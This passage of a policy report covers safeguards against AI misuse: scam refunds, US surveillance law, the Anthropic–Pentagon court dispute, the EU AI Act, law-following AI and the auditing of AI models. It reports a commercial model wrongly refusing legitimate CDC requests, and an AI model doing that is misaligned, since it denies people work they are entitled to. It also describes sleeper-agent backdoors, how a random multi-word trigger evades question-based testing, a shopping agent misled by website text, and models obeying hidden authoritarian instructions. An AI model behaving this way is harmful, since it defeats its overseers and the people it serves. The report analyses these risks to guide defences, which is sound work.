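Low rejection rates are weak evidence of caution, though, because banks told Frontier Economics that carelessness is hard to prove. One firm rejected over a quarter of claims on those grounds and others rejected none, which suggests that the rate depends as much on the bank as on the customer. A better reason to doubt the objection is that only 24 per cent of consumers knew about the rule in January 2025. People cannot become less careful because of a protection they have not heard of, but the test is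 therefore incomplete, and its result could change as awareness grows.

If carelessness increases, it should appear first in small purchases, where a refund makes up for most of the harm. The number of scam payments did rise again in spring and summer 2025, mainly in low-value scams over goods and services, but cheaper AI could explain that equally well. The objection is less plausible for large losses, since few people would risk their savings and months of emotional attachment to a scammer on the chance of a refund.

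Australia's proposal would test the small cases directly. The median reported loss there was A$400 in 2025, so a limit of A$3,000 would cover well over half of victims but a much smaller share of the money. That seems a sensible start, as long as the government can lower the limit if false claims increase.

Bank refunds can weaken other companies' incentives to prevent fraud, as well as customers'. UK Finance complains in its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) that refunds are not stopping the fraud that flourishes on social media. Banks would benefit from sharing the cost, but the complaint is reasonable, because a platform that earns money from a scam advert loses nothing when a bank refunds the victim. Under the new EU rules, a platform that knew about fraudulent content and left it up would have to repay the bank. The rules cover only fraud that someone has reported, so a platform could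 still save money by not looking for fraud itself.

A newer problem is who should pay when the customer's own AI agent makes the mistake. Suppose someone lets an agent spend up to $200, and text on a fraudulent shop's website causes it to spend $2,000. The customer authorised the agent but not that payment. PYMNTS's *FIS and Adyen Press Congress on AI Liability and Scam Warnings* (2026) reports that members of Congress raised the question at a hearing on 2 December 2026, where the payments company FIS told them to look to existing rules. A spending limit that the bank enforces and the agent cannot change would prevent most of the loss, whoever is legally liable.

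## Legal and institutional limits on governments and AI companies

Banks and platforms can refuse a criminal's requests, but they usually have to obey a government. When a government misuses AI, protection has to come from laws, courts and elected assemblies, and occasionally from the companies that supply the technology. In the United States, these institutions spent much of 2026 disputing what counts as mass surveillance.

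### What counts as mass surveillance

According to the Pentagon's chief technology officer, US law and Pentagon policy already bar mass surveillance of Americans. Just Security objects that this assurance leaves out data that agencies buy and Americans' communications that they pick up while spying on foreigners, both of which are huge sources of information.

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches, so police usually need a judge's warrant to conduct a search. Courts long held that this protection did not cover records people had given to a company, such as a bank or telephone company. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court made an exception for phone location records. Police had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's records without a warrant, and the court held that even seven days of records could reveal so much that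 the government needs a warrant to demand them. In June 2026, *Chatrie v. United States* extended this reasoning to shorter periods, since even a brief record can show a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally.

Both rulings concern records that the government forces a company to hand over. Agencies say they do not need a warrant when a broker sells them the data willingly. The argument has some logic, because an advertiser could buy the same records, but the government, unlike an advertiser, can arrest people. The person in the records also loses as much privacy when the government buys them as when it forces a company to hand them over.

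The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would stop federal agencies from buying certain sensitive data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. The House of Representatives passed it in 2024 with support from both parties, but the Senate did not take it up. A similar bill, the Government Surveillance Reform Act, was still pending in July 2026.

An agency that wants to know whether an American attended a rally therefore has several routes, with very different checks.

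| Route | Is a warrant necessary? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Order a company to hand over location records | Yes | A judge, in each case |
| Buy location records from a broker | No, according to the agencies | The agency itself |
| Collect messages between the American and a foreign target under Section 702 | No | A special court approves the procedures but does not choose the targets |
| Collect data in bulk abroad under Executive Order 12333 | No | The executive branch alone |

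A 2024 policy asks agencies to give extra protection to "sensitive" data they buy, but it lets each agency decide which data is sensitive. Location data does not automatically count.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the National Security Agency monitor foreigners abroad, and the agency had nearly 350,000 targets in 2025. It refuses to estimate how many Americans' messages it collects in the process. Just Security reports that the FBI has searched databases containing these messages millions of times for information about Americans. The special court that oversees the surveillance found "persistent and widespread" violations of the rules, including searches for people arrested at protests and for political donors.

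Section 702 lapsed in June 2026 after lawmakers disagreed over reforms and an intelligence nomination. The surveillance continued under approvals the court had already given. These last at most a year, so they will run out by June 2027. In July 2026, members of Congress were still trying to renew the law.

Language models also weaken the rules that protect Americans whose messages an agency has already collected. Agencies are supposed to delete most of this information after five years, unless a senior official confirms in writing that it has intelligence value. A model could draft those justifications in bulk. An official who had to approve 10,000 of them in an eight-hour day would have about three seconds for each. Intelligence reports replace an American's name with a label, and an analyst who wants the name must make a request that leaves a record. A model that identifies people as well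 as the one Lermen and colleagues tested might give the analyst the name without that request.

In 2024 President Biden issued rules for using AI in national security, but the Trump administration rescinded them on 5 June 2026. The replacement rules require AI to respect civil liberties and leave the details to a framework that was due in September. It isn't clear whether the government met that deadline. A president could cancel even a strict framework without Congress's approval.

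### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon banned using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that kill without a human decision. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) shows that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits, because it could not see the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model after delivering it.

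In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance "that existing law was not written to address".

On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. He said he would otherwise designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is dangerous and the second that it is essential.

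Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

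Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The case for it was based on a four-page memo in which Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, called Anthropic "hostile" and an unacceptable threat. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. It won in California on 27 August and lost in Washington on 25 September, when the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

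| | California ruling | Washington ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a procurement law dating from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What counts as a risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function |
| Did Anthropic fit the definition? | No | Yes |
| Why did the government act? | To punish Anthropic for its criticism, which violated its freedom of speech | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
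| Was the lack of advance notice unlawful? | Yes | No; Anthropic had a sufficient chance to respond later |
| Result | The judge set the designation aside and ruled the wider bans illegal | The designation stands |

The courts disagreed less about the definitions than the results suggest, because the 2018 law is broader than the one the California court interpreted. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) notes that the Washington judges had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower law. The courts did disagree about free speech. The Washington judges attributed the designation to the refused contract term, while Judge Rita Lin in California attributed it to Anthropic's public criticism.

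Lin's conclusion depended heavily on the government's conduct. Its lawyers had backed away from the claim that Anthropic could secretly access deployed models, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI. Their only remaining argument was that the Pentagon could not trust the company. Lin found that argument hard to reconcile with Michael's email and with the government's later talks with Anthropic about using its Mythos model in sensitive work.

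The Washington majority thought motive was irrelevant under the 2018 law, which "turns on *what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Anthropic could not change a deployed model, but it would train the next version, which the military would eventually need. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that she read the law as covering deliberate subversion by deceptive means, whereas Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, fears that the government could use the ruling to coerce other suppliers.

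On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, it argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier (*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026) expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are too few to support a confident forecast.

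A victory might come too late to restore the contracts. The Pentagon had moved 90 per cent of its classified AI work away from Anthropic by 10 September, according to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026). *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the rest would soon follow.

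### Should suppliers set limits?

The government argues that elected leaders answer to voters, whereas company executives do not. It also argues that if every supplier could choose which lawful missions its products served, the military would have to negotiate its operations with private firms. Michael told the court that Anthropic had expected the Pentagon to call it in real time to request an exception to its limits. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, although Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection to that use.

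Judges are cautious about second-guessing such concerns, especially in wartime. When the Washington court refused in April to suspend the designation, it weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against judicial interference in an active conflict (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

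These are good reasons for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, which Lin agreed it was free to do, but much weaker reasons for telling unrelated businesses to avoid Anthropic. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer justified the designation by the need to act quickly, and Anthropic's lawyer answered that the Pentagon could simply have stopped buying.

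The appeal to democracy is also more convincing for wars abroad than for surveillance at home. Voters can remove a government that fights a war badly, but they can't easily judge secret surveillance, and a government could use it against its opponents in the next election. The demand for "all lawful uses" also came from an appointed secretary, while the elected Congress has neither authorised nor banned mass analysis of purchased data. The reply that the law lags behind the technology is therefore strongest on the point where Anthropic refused, but it is an argument for a new law, and a company's contract is a poor substitute for one.

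OpenAI accepted the lawful-use standard and added its own limits. The wording it published in early March 2026 rules out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through purchased personal data. As written, this goes further than the Pentagon's usual definition. But because the ban covers only "intentional" surveillance, it may not apply to Americans' messages that an agency picks up while spying on foreigners, and outsiders cannot check how the Pentagon interprets the contract. Amodei, who runs a competing company, called the arrangement "safety theater" in an internal memo. Just Security counts OpenAI among the companies that have mostly accepted the government's view of what surveillance means.

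Even a limit that a supplier could enforce would be fragile, because a government with several suppliers can replace one that objects. The Pentagon did so in about seven months. Anthropic's refusal delayed the military's unrestricted use of a leading model and made the dispute public, but it did not prevent any particular kind of surveillance.

### The European Union's bans

The EU's AI Act bans several uses of AI by companies and public authorities. The bans took effect in February 2025, and since August 2025 companies that break them have risked fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

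| Banned use | Main exception or limit |
|---|---|
| Social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment, or to penalties in an unrelated part of life | Allows scoring for a specific lawful purpose, such as credit |
| Manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions | Applies only if significant harm results or is reasonably likely |
| Inferring political opinions, religion or sexual orientation from biometric data, such as faces | Does not cover inferences from what people write |
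| Building face databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras | Does not cover targeted collection |
| Predicting that someone will commit a crime from profiling alone | Allows tools that support a human assessment based on facts |
| Live facial recognition by police in public places | Allows searches for certain victims, imminent threats and suspects in serious crimes, usually with prior approval |

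The ban's restriction to biometric data matters most for language models, because the ban covers software that guesses a person's politics from a photograph but not a model that guesses them from forum posts. EU data protection law restricts such profiling, with exceptions for the police and security services. The ban on manipulation is also limited, because it requires significant harm. A chatbot that quietly argued against basic income, as in Velez and colleagues' experiment, would deceive its users, but a regulator would struggle to prove that level of harm.

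Hungary tested the AI Act's limit on facial recognition soon after the Act's bans began. In March 2025 its parliament passed a law that let the authorities ban Budapest Pride and let the police use facial recognition to identify people who attended such events. Civil liberties groups argued that this broke the Act because attending a banned march is a minor offence, not a serious crime. But the Act bans only live identification. Police who search recordings afterwards face stricter rules but no outright ban, and whether a search a few hours later counts as live is open to argument. The march went ahead in June with very large crowds, and public defiance seems to have protected the marchers at least as much as the Act did. The police later decided not to pursue those who took part.

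The Act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. It would not cover a European version of the Anthropic dispute, and it probably would not cover the purchase of phone-tracking software by Hungary's domestic intelligence service.

Enforcement of the EU AI Act depends mainly on national authorities, and many countries missed the August 2025 deadline for naming them. Each country also decides how far its own public bodies can be fined, so a government that wanted to break the Act's bans could exempt itself from fines. The European Commission could still sue that government in the EU's highest court, but such cases usually take years. The Act is a much stronger restraint on companies that want to sell in Europe than on a government that no longer respects the rules.

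### AI that refuses unlawful orders

A leader who has captured the courts and regulators can ignore most laws, so some researchers want to build limits into the AI itself. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) proposes designing AI agents to refuse to break the law even when their principals order it. This would restore part of the protection that is lost when a ruler replaces officials and soldiers, who can refuse illegal orders, with machines.

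AI models can refuse harmful requests, but they don't do so reliably. Most of the models Einwiller and colleagues tested followed a hidden instruction to promote authoritarian views. These were writing tasks, and nobody has tested whether an AI that runs part of an army would refuse to help its commander seize power.

AI models can also mistakenly refuse legitimate requests. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix the problem, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Such mistakes would give a general an honest reason to ask for a model that never refuses, but a dishonest general could use the same argument.

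Replacing many people with copies of one model also weakens a safeguard, because the copies will tend to make the same decision. If 100 officers learn of an illegal order and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of exposing it, the chance that at least one does so is over 99 per cent. With 100 copies of a model that has the same 5 per cent chance, the overall chance could stay close to 5 per cent. Good training could make every copy refuse the order, but one successful change to the model could make every copy obey. Using models from several developers would reduce this risk.

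The developer, or a government that held the model's files, could disable the safeguard by retraining the model. The Washington ruling may make the safeguard harder to sell. If the model refused an order that the Pentagon considered lawful, the Pentagon could argue that the developer had manipulated the product to deny its function.

An AI that obeys the law could still assist with abuses that the law doesn't prohibit. For example, it could profile every American from purchased data if it accepted government agencies' view that this requires no warrant. An AI's refusal to break the law would help most against clearly illegal acts, such as arresting legislators or cancelling an election.

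### Tests for hidden loyalties

The opposite danger is an AI that refuses its lawful commanders because it secretly serves someone else. Michael warned in his memo that Claude might contain "hidden biases or backdoors". At a hearing in July, government lawyers argued that AI models are too "enormous and opaque" for the Pentagon to evaluate like ordinary hardware, according to ABC News. If so, the models that replaced Claude have the same problem, since the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than others.

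Experiments give some idea of how well tests can detect hidden misbehaviour in AI models. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove this behaviour. Other Anthropic researchers soon found that a simple detector based on such models' internal activity could almost always predict when they were about to misbehave. But they tested it on models that Anthropic had built to misbehave in an obvious way, and a real conspirator would try to defeat the detector.

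*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes a blind test in which researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and gave four teams three days to discover it. Three teams could examine the model's internals and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only send the model questions, and it failed. The experiment was small, with four teams and one model, but the result suggests that testers need far more access than an ordinary customer has.

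Questioning a model may never be enough to rule out a hidden loyalty. If the loyalty activates only when the model reads six words chosen at random from a list of 2,000, there are 6.4 × 10¹⁹ possible phrases, and a tester who tried a billion of them would have about a 1 in 64 billion chance of finding the right one. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) proved more generally, in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, that if standard digital signatures are secure, someone can plant a backdoor that no practical test based on questions alone will detect.

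Testers therefore also need to know how the company trained the model, including what data it used and who could change it. A company could defeat even a thorough test by showing the testers one model and delivering another. The buyer can prevent this by checking that the digital fingerprints of the two files match. This check does not help if the testers work for the person who planted the loyalty.

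### Access for several branches of government

A parliament or court with its own advanced AI could examine an executive's claims without relying on the executive's systems. For example, it could search millions of documents for illegal spending or check the government's account of a surveillance programme.

An earlier reform gives the idea some support. In 1974, during a struggle with President Nixon over spending, Congress created the Congressional Budget Office so it would not have to depend on the president's figures. The office has produced its own estimates ever since, under presidents of both parties. However, it controls no troops, and its analysis matters only because Congress has the power to vote on budgets.

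The Anthropic dispute shows how easily a president could disable shared access. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, the executive agency that handles government purchasing, arranged to supply Claude to all three branches. On the day of Trump's order, it announced it was suspending Anthropic's models on the AI platform it runs for federal agencies. Congress and the courts would be safer if they paid for their own separate contracts and used models running on computers that the executive does not control.

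The other branches of government would also need information for their AI to analyse. The executive could leave a legislature's AI running but classify the records it needed. Shared access to AI so protects best where the law already gives the other branches a right to see the evidence.

### Outside evaluators inside companies

Hidden loyalties in a powerful model and secret internal use of it would begin inside AI companies, where courts and legislators see very little. One proposal would place independent evaluators permanently inside these companies, with access to unreleased models, training records and staff.

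The audit experiment supports the case for deep access, and banking offers evidence about whether inspectors can act on what they find. US regulators assign teams of examiners to large banks. Silicon Valley Bank's examiners had 31 unresolved findings against it when it collapsed in March 2023. They had noticed many of the problems but had not made the bank fix them in time. AI evaluators who can only write reports could likewise find problems that companies don't fix in time.

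The EU's code of practice for developers of the most advanced AI models asks signatories to use independent outside evaluators, with exceptions such as when a developer cannot find qualified ones. The code is voluntary, but developers that do not sign must show another way that they comply with the AI Act. Such evaluations mainly test for dangers such as help with weapons, so they could miss an executive's private use of a model.

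An AI company can usually disable evaluation as a safeguard more easily than anyone else can, by narrowing the evaluators' access, delaying their reports or ending the arrangement. A government could also press a company to exclude evaluators from classified work, where an illegal order would be most likely to appear. Evaluators need to be able to report to a body that neither the company's chief executive nor the president controls, such as a legislative committee that includes opposition members.

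The public would also need to know if AI evaluators' access ended. Publicly traded US companies must announce within four business days when their auditor resigns or is dismissed. A similar rule for AI evaluators would cost little and make it much harder to dismiss them quietly.
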